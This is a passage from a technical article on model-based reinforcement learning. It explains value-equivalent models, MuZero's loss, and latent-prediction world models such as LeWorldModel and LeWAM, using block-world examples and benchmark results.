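Each pairing of a policy with a function tests the model. Adding policies or functions can rule out more models but never the true one. For example, one function might equal 1 when the lamp in the block world is on and 0 when it is off. Its Bellman update is the expected reward plus γ times the probability that the lamp will be on at the next step. Even with this single function, a model with the right rewards passes only if it predicts that probability correctly.

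A designer can write a similar function for any single state of the environment. If V contains every function and Π every policy, a model has to get every transition probability right, so only the true model passes. A small number of tests is enough to ensure this, because a model that passes for a few functions also passes for all their weighted sums. The block and lamp together have eight possible states, so if the rewards are known, eight independent functions and two policies ("always push left" and "always push right") are enough to determine the entire model.

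Grimm and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model only on the policies and functions that planning will use. Many models may pass this test, so the designer can choose whichever is simplest to learn or store.

### Tests with restricted models

They compared this approach with maximum likelihood in three small environments. In Four Rooms, an agent moves through a grid of 68 squares towards a rewarded corner, and 10% of its moves go in a random direction. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. In cart-pole, which has continuous states, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

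In each environment, the researchers recorded a million transitions under random actions and fitted a model by one of the two methods. They used the model to find a policy, then tested that policy in the real environment. They also limited the model's capacity. In the two grid environments, they forced every predicted transition through fewer intermediate groups than there were states. For the set V, they used either the value functions of randomly generated policies or functions that the agent itself could represent. In cart-pole, V consisted of five random neural networks, replaced at every training update.

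When V contained the value functions of random policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every comparison, and their advantage was largest where capacity was most limited. They also did better overall with the other choice of V, including in cart-pole, where both the model and the value function were neural networks.

This supports the argument from limited capacity, but only narrowly. The agent received the true state of the environment, so the experiments tested how to train a dynamics model, not what an encoder should keep from an image. The advantage also depends on the limit on capacity. With enough capacity and data, maximum likelihood would recover the true transition probabilities, and no other model would allow better planning. Although a network can easily model all of Catch, capacity would still be a limit on a city street, where no network can model everything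 a camera might see.

### Proper value equivalence

The full set of functions includes many, like the lamp function, that are not the value function of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, found a way to leave these out. Instead of comparing one Bellman update, they compare the results of k updates in a row. The starting guess v then counts only in proportion to γᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. In the limit, the guess no longer matters, and the comparison is between the policy's value in the model and its value in the environment. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

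v_π in the model = v_π in the environment, for every π in Π.

The designer now has to choose only the policies. Even if Π contains every policy, many different models can satisfy the definition, and any of them is good enough to plan with. Grimm and colleagues show that Π only needs to include the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. If all of these have the same values in the model as in the environment, a policy that is best in one is also best in the other. Leaving out even one deterministic policy removes this guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

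A model that satisfies the definition can be very unlike the environment. Suppose the only policy considered is "always push right", under which the block world's four cells are worth 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. A model in which the block never moves gets all four values right if the cells give rewards of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at every step, because with a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a cell forever is worth ten times its reward per step. Grimm and colleagues use a similar construction in their proofs. MuZero's loss would penalise this model, because it also includes errors in the reward at each step, and the real reward in the first three cells is 0.

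A model can give the correct value for every policy and still have unrealistic transitions. In Four Rooms, one model that Grimm and colleagues examined contained many diagonal moves that the environment doesn't allow, but these errors balanced out, so every policy had the same value as in the real grid. Anyone who inferred the layout of the rooms from this model's transitions would get it wrong.

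The researchers also trained 120 models for each of six values of k, the number of updates, ranging from one to the infinite limit. As k increased, the trained models were more spread out, and so were those that produced good policies. In another test, limited-capacity models trained to be correct only for deterministic policies gave better plans than those trained to be correct for all policies. Both results fit the idea that a small model is easier to train adequately when it has fewer requirements to meet.

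### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues then connected the definition to MuZero. They simplified its loss to squared errors in reward and value, left out the policy term, and treated the search's value estimates as the network's own. They also assumed that the largest error in the learned value function is at most a fixed multiple of its average error over the states the agent visits. Under these conditions, for some constant C,

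C × (average MuZero loss) ≥ ‖v_π − M_πᴷ v_π‖²

The right-hand side measures how much K updates with the model change the policy's true values. It is zero if the model is proper value equivalent for π.

The proof combines two parts of the loss. The value error before the first predicted step limits how far the learned value function can be from v_π. The value error after K steps, together with the reward errors along the way, limits how far K steps in the model can differ from K steps in the environment. If all these errors are small, the model's updates must leave v_π almost unchanged.

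The guarantee covers only the policy the agent followed when it collected the data. Optimal planning would require correct values for every deterministic policy. Because a search looks for better actions than the current policy would take, it can easily reach parts of the tree that the guarantee doesn't cover. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero's training might include enough policies and functions to cover roughly what planning requires. The later proof does not establish this, and only experiments can show how well a trained model evaluates other policies.

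To include more policies, they saved earlier versions of the agent during training and added a loss that trained the model to predict those policies' values too. They tested this on the 57 Atari games with 500 million frames of play, a small fraction of the original 20 billion. The median score rose by what they call a small but significant amount. The theory predicts this, but the extra loss might also have helped simply by giving the network more to learn from.

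### When the model can drop the lamp

Proper value equivalence gives an exact condition for ignoring part of the environment. Suppose the state consists of two parts, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on the first. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model can then give the second part any behaviour and still be proper value equivalent. They compare the second part to the background of an image.

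In the block world, the first part is the block and the second is the lamp. With two actions in each of four cells, there are 16 deterministic policies that depend only on the block. None of their values depends on the lamp, so a model in which the lamp is always off is just as good as the true one for evaluating them. The best policy, pushing right in every cell, is one of the 16, so an agent planning with this model can still find it.

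But there are 256 deterministic policies if the robot can also look at the lamp. Under one of them, the robot pushes right when the lamp is on and left when it is off. Suppose the block starts in the third cell with the lamp on. The robot pushes it into the fourth cell, the lamp goes off, and the robot pushes it back. Repeating this forever earns a reward on every second step, for a total value of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. If the lamp is off at the start, the robot pushes the block back and forth between the third and second cells and never earns a reward.

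For this policy, the lamp makes the difference between a value of 4.74 and 0. A model that leaves out the lamp has to give both situations the same value. The model in which the lamp is always off does no better. It gives the first situation a value of only 0.9, because it predicts that the robot will push left forever after one visit to the fourth cell.

The same can happen with the screen of random pixels. If a policy pushes right whenever the first pixel is white, the policy's value depends on that pixel. So if a model must be correct for every possible policy, even noise is relevant.

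A model can freely discard irrelevant detail only for a particular set of policies. In the original task, a designer loses nothing by ignoring policies that look at the lamp, since none of them does better than always pushing right. Ignoring them is no longer safe once the reward depends on the lamp, as in the earlier example of a changed task.

MuZero's set of policies emerges during training rather than being fixed in advance. Its networks start with random weights and may respond to anything in the image, so the agent's first policies could depend on the lamp. Their value targets would then train the encoder to store it. Once the agent has learned to always push right, the targets no longer do this, but no term in the loss specifically removes the lamp. The encoder could instead drop the lamp early. The policy could then no longer respond to it, because the policy reads only the latent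 state, and later training would not teach the encoder to store it again as long as the lamp had no effect on reward. Two agents that end up with the same policy could therefore differ in whether their latent states contain the lamp.

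## The case for predicting future latent states

Training on observations gives a model something to learn at every step, but it also requires the model to account for everything the camera sees. Researchers who train a model to predict its own future latent states want to remove that requirement while keeping a training signal at every step. In the block world, such a model could ignore the random screen and still predict perfectly. It could also start learning before the agent had found a reward, which a decision-trained model can't do.

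Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known case for predicting future latent states in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Wollowski (2024), in a summary with the same title, quotes him as wanting machines that learn more like animals and humans, driven by "intrinsic objectives" instead of external supervision or rewards. LeCun's slides (2023) list learning to represent the world "in a non task-specific way" among his aims, which a model trained on one task's reward would not do.

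LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), encodes two related inputs, such as a video frame and the next, and predicts one encoding from the other. It is "non-generative", meaning it never produces the second input itself. LeCun also proposes a hierarchy of such models for planning, and a way to train them so that their representations are both informative and predictable, according to Choe (2022) in *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*.

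The latent state has to be both informative and predictable, and these requirements conflict. A complete copy of the frame is as informative as possible, but parts of it can't be predicted. The prediction loss measures only predictability, so a constant state can minimize it while containing no information. Every system of this kind therefore needs something else to keep the state informative.

### Why a constant state minimises the loss

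Let E be the encoder and P the dynamics model, with zₜ = E(oₜ). The basic loss is

L = ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

If the encoder E returns the same vector c for every frame and the predictor P returns c for every input, then L = ‖c − c‖² = 0. A squared distance can't be negative, so no encoder can achieve a lower loss. Training can approach this solution gradually. Dividing all the encoder's outputs by ten and adjusting P to match cuts the loss by a factor of 100 without improving any prediction.

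Value learning also trains a network partly on its own predictions, but the risk is not the same, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Each value target includes a real reward, which ties the network to the environment, while nothing in the latent-prediction loss does this.

Collapse can also be partial, when a state of many numbers varies in only a few independent directions. Ni and colleagues trained states of 50 numbers for simulated robots, and these states initially varied in all 50 directions. When they let the loss adjust the encoding of the next frame as well as the prediction, the number of directions fell sharply and the agents earned less reward.

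### Ways to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to treat the encoding of the next frame as a fixed target. This is a stop-gradient, the device that DreamerV3 uses in its KL terms. The encoder can then no longer reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. In a common variant, the target comes from a second copy of the encoder whose weights θ̄ slowly follow those of the first:

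θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ between 0 and 1

A constant encoder still has zero loss under either method. When these methods work, they do so by changing the path training takes, so the loss alone does not explain their success.

A contrastive loss changes the minimum itself. The model has to pick out the true next state from a set of N candidates, the rest of which are encodings of other frames. If ẑ is the prediction and z₊ the correct candidate, a typical loss is

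L = −ln[exp(ẑ·z₊) / Σⱼ exp(ẑ·zⱼ)]

A constant encoder makes all the candidates identical, so its accuracy is no better than chance and its loss is ln N. Encoding anything predictable that distinguishes one frame from another lowers the loss. In the block world, that would include both the lamp and the block, as long as the candidates differ in both. The drawback is that what the encoder learns depends on which other frames the designer supplies. In 2022, LeCun proposed a method without such comparisons.

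Other methods penalise collapse directly. PLDM, a model for planning from recorded data, adds a penalty when the standard deviation of any coordinate of z across a batch of frames falls below 1. A constant encoder incurs the maximum penalty. This penalty alone would still let every coordinate copy the lamp, so PLDM also penalises covariance between coordinates. Other terms encourage smooth change over time, apply similar variance and covariance penalties within each recording, and train a network to recover the action from two successive states. The complete loss has seven terms and six weights to tune.

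*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) replaces all of these penalties with one, called SIGReg. It pushes the encoded frames towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the encoded frames onto 1,024 random directions. It measures how far the distribution along each direction is from a standard bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley test statistic, and averages the results. If the distribution along every possible direction is a standard bell curve, the whole cloud must be Gaussian (the Cramér–Wold theorem). A constant encoder puts every frame at one point, so its distribution is far from a bell curve along every direction.

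SIGReg makes the state vary, but it doesn't specify what information the state should encode. In the block world, the block and lamp have only eight combinations, so a state that records nothing else has at most eight distinct values, which can't form a Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions. SIGReg would therefore push the encoder to also store some information about the screen. The prediction loss would discourage this, and the weight on SIGReg would determine how much of that information the encoder stores.

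Freezing a pretrained encoder also avoids the problem, as it does in Dreamer 4. DINO-WM trains only a dynamics model on top of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on more than 100 million images. However, the state can then contain only the information that the encoder learned to keep during pretraining.

Finally, reward and value losses can tie the state to the task, because a constant can't predict rewards that vary. This doesn't work while every recorded reward is zero. Predicting the agent's recorded actions can also help, and doesn't require rewards. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) removed SIGReg from LeWorldModel and tested its state on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Their linear probes recovered nothing about the agent, the block or the action. When the model also had to predict actions, its state kept most of that information without SIGReg.

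The failed model's state still varied in about 16 effective directions, compared with 94 when SIGReg was on. Counting directions is therefore not enough to show that a state contains anything useful.

### When self-prediction learns useful features

Tang and colleagues explain why a stop-gradient can work even though a constant encoder has zero loss. In their simplified setting, the encoder is a matrix Φ that assigns k numbers to each state x of the environment, and the dynamics model is a k × k matrix P. The environment moves from x to y under a fixed policy. The loss is E‖PᵀΦᵀx − Φᵀy‖², and no gradient passes through the target Φᵀy. They assume P is always the best predictor for the current Φ and training takes infinitely small steps.

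Write e for the prediction error, PᵀΦᵀx − Φᵀy. Because P is the best linear predictor, its errors are uncorrelated with its inputs:

E[Φᵀx eᵀ] = 0

Gradient descent changes Φ in proportion to −E[x eᵀ]Pᵀ. Multiplying this change by Φᵀ gives −E[Φᵀx eᵀ]Pᵀ, which is also zero. Each update is therefore at right angles to the features that Φ already has, so ΦᵀΦ keeps its initial value throughout training. The features can rotate but can't shrink or become copies of one another, so an encoder that starts with k different features still has k at the end.

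Both assumptions matter. In simulations on 100 random environments, the features began to merge when Tang and colleagues either let gradients flow through the target or added noise to the best predictor. This suggests that the dynamics model should learn faster than the encoder, which may happen in practice because the dynamics model is often the smaller network.

Ni and colleagues extended the proof to dynamics models that take actions as input, encoders that read a history of observations, and slow-moving targets. They also found an advantage of stop-gradients in random environments. There, the expected loss has two parts:

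E‖ẑ − z′‖² = ‖ẑ − E[z′]‖² + Var(z′)

Here ẑ is the prediction and z′ is the encoding of the actual next frame. The first part is prediction error, and the second is random variation that no predictor can remove. If gradients flow through the target, the encoder may learn to make the target vary less even if this makes predictions worse. The paper proves that with a stop-gradient, training has stopping points at which the state correctly predicts the average next state. It gives no such guarantee without one.

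An encoder can avoid collapse and still learn features that aren't useful. Tang and colleagues address this with a result about the environment's transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from each state to every other. An eigenvector of this matrix gives each state a number whose expected value at the next step is a fixed multiple, λ, of its present value. If λ is 1 or −1, the feature is perfectly predictable, and if λ is 0, the present value doesn't help predict the next one. The result assumes that the matrix is symmetric, so that every move is as likely as its reverse, that the data cover all states equally, and that the initial features are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Under these assumptions, training never lowers a score that, for a set of eigenvectors, is the sum of λ². This score is highest when the encoder holds the k eigenvectors with the largest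 |λ|.

The block world meets the condition on the matrix if the robot pushes left and right at random. The lamp, coded as 1 for on and −1 for off, flips at every step, so it has λ = −1. Any pixel of the screen, coded the same way, has λ = 0. The block's position gives features with λ of about 0.71, 0 and −0.71, and a constant feature has λ = 1. An encoder with room for two features therefore gets its highest score, 1 + 1 = 2, from the constant feature and the lamp. Replacing the lamp with the best block feature would lower the score to 1.5. The theory supports LeCun's hope that the encoder will leave out the screen, but in this example the encoder also leaves out the block, which is the only thing the task depends on.

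A larger encoder would have room for the block too. The dynamics model in this result doesn't see the robot's actions, and knowing them would make the block's next position certain. If the robot always pushes right, the block never moves back, so the matrix is no longer symmetric and the theorem doesn't apply. Tang and colleagues found a three-state environment of this kind in which training made almost no progress, and corrected this by training a second set of features to predict backwards in time. Even with a symmetric matrix, training can stop before it reaches the best features, and the features partly collapse when training takes steps of ordinary size.

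The proofs therefore explain why collapse is avoidable, but they don't cover deep networks trained on images. In Ni and colleagues' experiments on 20 small grid worlds, slow-moving targets kept the state's independent directions, while stop-gradients on the current encoder lost some of them, although the theory treats the two alike.

### Adding latent prediction to reward and value

Researchers have used latent prediction in two main ways. Some add it to a model that also learns reward and value for a fixed task. Others train the model without reward and specify the task later with an image of the desired outcome.

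| System | Encoder | Main safeguard against collapse | How it scores a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | trained with the model | fixed targets, reward and value losses | predicted reward and value |
| TD-MPC2 | trained with the model | fixed targets, reward and value losses | predicted reward and value |
| PLDM | trained with the model | variance and covariance penalties | distance to the goal's latent state |
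| LeWorldModel | trained with the model | SIGReg | distance to the goal's latent state |
| DINO-WM | frozen image encoder | encoder never changes | distance to the goal's latent state |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | frozen video encoder | encoder never changes | distance to the goal's latent state |

EfficientZero keeps MuZero's networks and tree search, but it also encodes the frame that actually followed. It trains the predicted state to point in the same direction as that encoding, which is held fixed as the target. Each step therefore provides a whole vector to learn from, even when the reward is zero.

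TD-MPC2, the second version of TD-MPC, works with continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It encodes the first observation of a short recording, then uses the recorded actions to predict each later latent state. Training adjusts the encoder and dynamics model to reduce the same three errors as in TD-MPC, which are the errors in predicted latent state, reward and value, summed over all steps. The target for the value prediction combines the actual reward with the estimated value of what follows. A separate policy network learns to choose actions with high predicted value.

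To choose an action, TD-MPC2 goes through these steps.

1. It encodes the current observation as z₀.
2. It draws many short action sequences at random and adds some proposed by the policy network.
3. It rolls out each sequence in latent space and gives it the score Σₕ γʰR(zₕ, aₕ) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H), where the sum runs over the H steps of the plan, R is the predicted reward and Q is the predicted value of taking an action in a given state.
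4. It shifts the random distribution towards the sequences with the highest scores, and repeats the search.
5. It carries out the first action and plans again from the next observation.

The Q term lets a plan of a few steps account for rewards far beyond its end. In the block world, a two-step plan from the leftmost cell never reaches the rewarded cell, but Q would still show that pushing right is better.

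In both systems, latent prediction provides a training signal when rewards are rare, and the reward and value losses train the encoder to keep information about the block. But the reward and value losses also mean that the state is again partly fitted to one task.

### Planning towards an image of the goal

A reward-free model learns only from recorded observations and actions. To use it, someone supplies an image of the desired result, such as a cup on a shelf. The planner encodes this image and looks for actions whose predicted final state is close to the encoding. A new task needs a new image but no further training, which is what LeCun means by a representation that isn't specific to a task.

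PLDM trains its encoder and dynamics model together, while DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC train only the dynamics model. V-JEPA 2-AC uses a video encoder trained to predict the latent states of hidden parts of a video, and it has planned for physical robots using images of intermediate goals. When the encoder is frozen, latent prediction trains the dynamics model but doesn't change what the state contains. DINO-WM therefore provides little evidence about whether predicting the results of actions is a good way to train an encoder. PLDM and LeWorldModel test this more directly.

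LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Its encoder turns each image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. Its dynamics model takes up to three past states, together with blocks of five consecutive actions, and predicts the state after the latest block. The loss has just two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Z is the set of encoded frames in the batch, and λ is a weight, normally 0.1. Gradients flow through both the prediction and the target, with no stop-gradient or slow-moving copy. The two terms correspond closely to LeCun's two requirements, that a representation be predictable and informative. LeCun is one of the paper's authors.

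The model plans with the cross-entropy method, as follows.

1. It encodes the current frame and the goal image.
2. It draws 300 random plans, each with five blocks of five actions.
3. It rolls out each plan and measures the squared distance between the final predicted state and the goal's latent state.
4. It keeps the 30 best plans, fits a new random distribution to them and draws again, up to 30 times on Push-T and 10 times on other tasks.
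5. It carries out all 25 actions of the resulting plan, then observes the scene and plans again.

### How well LeWorldModel plans

On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of attempts, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. It also did better than both on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated 3D robot arm, and both DINO-WM and PLDM did better on Two-Room, where an agent has to go through a door to a target in the next room. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mainly because it represents a frame with about 1/200 as many vectors.

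The tasks were short. For Push-T, the researchers took the start and the goal from the same recorded episode, 25 steps apart, and allowed 50 steps to reach the goal. The comparison with PLDM also depends on choices unrelated to the loss. Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM's weights on Push-T and then used them in every environment, although PLDM's designers had tuned them for each one. When both models planned by following gradients with the Adam optimiser, the gap on Push-T shrank to four percentage points, 84% against 80%.

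SIGReg simplifies the loss, but performance also depends on other design choices. Maes and colleagues present λ as the only setting that needs tuning, and success stayed above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2. However, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 78% when they removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Success on Push-T fell to 86% with an added reconstruction loss. The paper's proposed explanation is that the decoder made the encoder store visual details that planning didn't need. This is a fairly direct comparison of training targets because the rest of the model stayed the same. However, it covers only one task, and results with the decoder varied considerably between runs.

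Maes and colleagues think SIGReg itself may explain the poor result in Two-Room, the simplest environment. The agent's position takes only two numbers to describe, so it is difficult to spread the encoded frames over a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But probes recovered the position about as well from their model's latent states as from PLDM's, which suggests the problem is in the dynamics model or the planner instead. They list three other limits. Planning works only over short horizons, the recordings have to cover the environment well, and the model needs to know which action was taken at every step.

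*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) identifies a more basic difficulty with planning towards an image. A model can predict perfectly even when distances in its latent space poorly reflect how far away a goal is. Suppose the current state is at (0, 0) and two goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is closer. If we multiply the first coordinate of every latent state by 10 and adjust the dynamics model to match, the predictions are just as exact, but the first goal is now at (10, 0) and the second is closer.

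SIGReg would rule out this change because it requires the same spread in every direction. Latent distance can still be misleading, because in Two-Room a target just behind the wall may look close but require a long detour. Sommer and Schilling tested LeWorldModel there with the cross-entropy method. Success was 84% when the goal was 25 steps away and 13% when it was 100 steps away. They then replaced latent distance with a network trained on recordings to estimate the number of steps remaining. Success rose to 100% and 73%, and their own learned planner, which also used this estimate, reached 99% on the distant goals. Every plan still covered only 25 steps, so the improvement came from a better estimate of how far the plan's end point was from the goal. That estimate is a learned value function, which reward-free training had left out.

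### Design choices that affect planning

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), again including LeCun, started from DINO-WM and changed one part at a time. They used simulated mazes, block pushing and robot arms, along with DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. They kept the encoders frozen, so the results concern the dynamics model and the planner.

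DINO's image encoders did clearly better than the V-JEPA video encoders, which the researchers attribute to DINO's sharper separation of objects. When an object moves, only a few parts of the latent state change, which may be easier for the dynamics model to learn. Adding readings from the robot's joints also helped consistently. Without them, a simulated arm would get near its goal and then oscillate, because the last small movements barely changed the image's latent state.

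The dynamics model needed at least two past frames, since a single frame doesn't show velocity. Three frames worked best in simulation and five on the real recordings in DROID. Training on longer rollouts made the model more robust to its own errors but made each single prediction slightly less accurate. The best rollout length was two steps in simulation and six on DROID. Larger networks helped only on DROID.

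Searching with the cross-entropy method and squared latent distance worked best overall. Planning by gradient descent worked well on simple reaching tasks, where the agent can move straight towards the goal, but got stuck in mazes, where the agent sometimes has to move away from the goal first.

Combining the best choices raised success from 64% to 79% on a task that required getting past a wall, and from 66% to 70% on Push-T. V-JEPA 2-AC still did slightly better on a simulated object-placing task, at 33% against 31%. The Push-T figures aren't comparable with those from LeWorldModel's tests, where DINO-WM scored 92%, because the test procedures differed.

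Terver and colleagues also found that a model could predict a long sequence of actions accurately and still fail at the task, which fits Sommer and Schilling's finding about latent distance. Terver and colleagues acknowledge another limit: all their dynamics models make a single prediction and train on squared error, so when several futures are possible they learn the average, much as a pixel predictor blends the two faces of a tossed coin. Dropping the coin from the state would solve this only if the task didn't depend on how it landed.

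### Learning actions together with dynamics

LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds a policy to LeWorldModel's approach. One encoder feeds two branches of a network with about 17 million parameters. The first predicts the next latent state. The second learns to turn random noise into the recorded action sequences, so it can represent several ways of reaching a goal. The encoder learns from both branches' errors and from SIGReg.

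At planning time, the policy proposes several action sequences and the dynamics branch predicts where each one leads. LeWAM then adjusts the actions by gradient descent to bring the predicted final state closer to the goal, and uses the best result. Starting from plausible actions avoids much of the search, so LeWAM produces 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel.

Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts and LeWorldModel in 50.9%. The largest gains came in tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as Transport, where success rose from 2.8% to 83.3%. With goals 100 steps away, the average success rate over four tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so distant goals remain difficult.

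Much of the improvement seems to come from the policy. On four of the tasks, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time without any planning. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and planned with LeWAM's dynamics branch, LeWAM was only competitive with LeWorldModel on Push-T, although it did better at moving a cube. Removing SIGReg, however, lowered success on Push-T by 25 percentage points.

The researchers also trained LeWAM on demonstrations for three tasks with a physical robot, where it acted directly from its policy. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials. Diffusion Policy, an established method for imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 35. π0.5, a much larger model that also takes language instructions, succeeded in 26. A version of LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded in 32, so an encoder trained from scratch on the demonstrations did about as well as one pretrained on video.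 Each task needed its own trained model, and the researchers have not yet tested LeWAM with unfamiliar objects or camera angles.

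## Irrelevant detail, and which target handles it better

The main objection to reconstruction is that it makes a model use capacity on parts of the image that don't matter for the task. Suppose a white ball (1) covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 frame, about 0.1%, and the background is black (0). A decoder that draws everything except the ball has a total squared error of 4. A decoder that draws the ball but makes every other pixel too bright by 0.05, a change few people would notice, has an error of 4,092 × 0.05² ≈ 10.2. Correcting the brightness therefore reduces the loss more than drawing the ball does, even in a game where only the ball matters.

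This causes trouble only if the rest of the image varies and the model is short of capacity or training time. If the background looks the same in every frame, the decoder can store it in its weights, so it takes up no room in the latent state. Once the model reconstructs everything else correctly, the ball accounts for all the remaining error, so further training will teach the model to reconstruct it.

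### Why reconstruction favours large variations

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) turns this intuition into a theory. It begins with a linear encoder and decoder, so each number in the latent state is a weighted sum of pixels. If the state has room for K numbers, the lowest squared error comes from keeping the K directions in which the images vary most, which is called principal component analysis. Suppose changes in lighting have a variance of 50 across a dataset and the movement of a ball has a variance of 2. Whatever the task is, a state with room for one number will keep the lighting, because that leaves an error of 2 instead of 50.

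Real encoders are nonlinear, but Balestriero and LeCun prove that the linear analysis still describes a high-capacity encoder at the start of training, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. They also trained two classifiers on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. The one trained on only the directions of greatest variation, which held 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. The one trained on only the directions of least variation, which held 20% of the variance, reached 55%. When they trained autoencoders on full images, the networks learned the high-variance directions first and the others far more slowly.

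Backgrounds increased the mismatch between the features needed for reconstruction and those needed for classification. For images without backgrounds, the two tasks needed much the same features, even when the state was only a fifth of the size of the input. For TinyImagenet's photographs, which have backgrounds, the overlap in features grew only in proportion to the size of the state.

Another of their experiments suggests that adding a second loss could help. They trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs of ten kinds of object, and one of each pair also learned to classify the images. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%. The features that classification needs have little effect on the reconstruction loss, so a second loss can put them into the state without making the reconstructions worse. Dreamer's reward loss could do the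 same for features that predict reward, if the agent finds some reward.

Hiding parts of the image, as Dreamer 4 does when it trains its autoencoder, can also help, though the best patch size depends on the dataset. Adding Gaussian noise to the image makes no difference in the linear theory.

All of this evidence comes from classifying still images, so it may overstate the problem for control. Telling two breeds of dog apart can depend on fine texture, while controlling a robot mostly depends on where things are. A robot arm that sweeps across the frame changes many pixels, so the reconstruction loss strongly penalizes a model that doesn't encode the arm's position.

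### When latent prediction provably does better

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025), Van Assel, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues study when a loss in latent space has the advantage over reconstruction. They compare two ways of learning from randomly altered copies of an image. The reconstruction method encodes an altered copy and decodes the original. The joint-embedding method encodes two altered copies and trains the encoder to give them the same latent state, with a constraint that prevents collapse.

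Their theory assumes linear networks and Gaussian noise, with the useful features and the noise in separate directions. The alterations also vary the noise directions, by an amount α relative to the noise itself. With unlimited data, each method discards all the noise only if α is above a certain threshold. In the simplest case there is one useful direction with variance s and one noise direction with variance λ, and the alterations add a further variance θ to the useful direction. The two thresholds then reduce to:

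joint embedding: α² > θ/s

reconstruction: α² > λ(s + θ)/s² − 1

The noise variance λ doesn't appear in the first condition because joint embedding compares how consistent each direction is between the two copies, relative to its own size. Reconstruction also weighs each direction by its absolute size. If s and θ are both 1, joint embedding needs α² above 1 however strong the noise is. Reconstruction needs α² above 199 when λ is 100, but doesn't need the noise to be altered when λ is below 0.5. The two methods have the same requirement at λ = 1, where the noise varies as much as the signal. Van Assel and colleagues prove more generally that reconstruction is preferable for weak noise and joint embedding for strong noise.

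They then tested trained networks on photographs damaged by pixelation, noise and blur. As the damage rose from the lowest level to the highest, the accuracy of a classifier trained on a reconstruction model's features fell by an average of 25.1%. For two joint-embedding models, DINO and BYOL, it fell by 10.5% and 12.4%. BYOL used a different kind of network from the others, so its figure is less comparable.

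The theory doesn't cover sequences of frames, but two successive frames are rather like two altered copies of one scene. A screen of random pixels changes completely between them, so a latent-predicting model can learn to ignore it. But the argument gives no reason to expect the model to ignore a background that stays the same throughout a recording.

### Agents with moving backgrounds

To test how irrelevant detail affects an agent, *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) compared three agents that differed only in how they learned from observations. The first was Dreamer, which reconstructs each frame. The second was trained with a contrastive loss to use its state and the upcoming actions to pick out patches of the true future frame from patches of other frames. The third learned to predict the encoding of a future frame, as produced by a slowly updated copy of its encoder. All three also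 learned to predict reward. Li trained them on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies learn to run, walk or balance.

With plain backgrounds, the three agents performed about equally. Li then added coloured balls bouncing behind the body. The contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the tasks, while the third agent barely improved on any of them. With natural video in the background, the contrastive agent clearly beat both others on every task. Dreamer made little progress, and the third agent stayed close to random play.

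Removing the decoder was therefore not enough to make an agent robust. Li suspects that the third agent met its target by encoding the motion of the balls, which is easy to predict. The contrastive loss could reward this too, because the balls also help to identify the right frame. Li credits the comparison of separate patches, which requires the state to encode information about every region, but did not test this idea on its own. The study is also small, with three training runs per task, and it reports results only as learning curves.

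*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) keeps reconstruction but limits what the model has to reconstruct. It divides DreamerV3's 64 by 64 image into a grid of 64 patches. Before each new frame arrives, a small network uses the previous latent state to give every patch a weight between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the frame by these weights, then encodes and reconstructs only the filtered frame.

A penalty on the total weight pushes the filter to hide as much of the image as possible, which could mean all of it. To prevent this, the model must also infer from successive encoded frames which action the agent took, a task called inverse dynamics. It can do so only if the filter lets through the parts of the image that the agent's actions affect.

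Islam and Huber tested the system on six tasks, with and without distracting backgrounds. In the distracting version, they replaced the background with a randomly chosen video frame at every step, so no model could predict the next background. The table gives average scores over five training runs, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, distracting |
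|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
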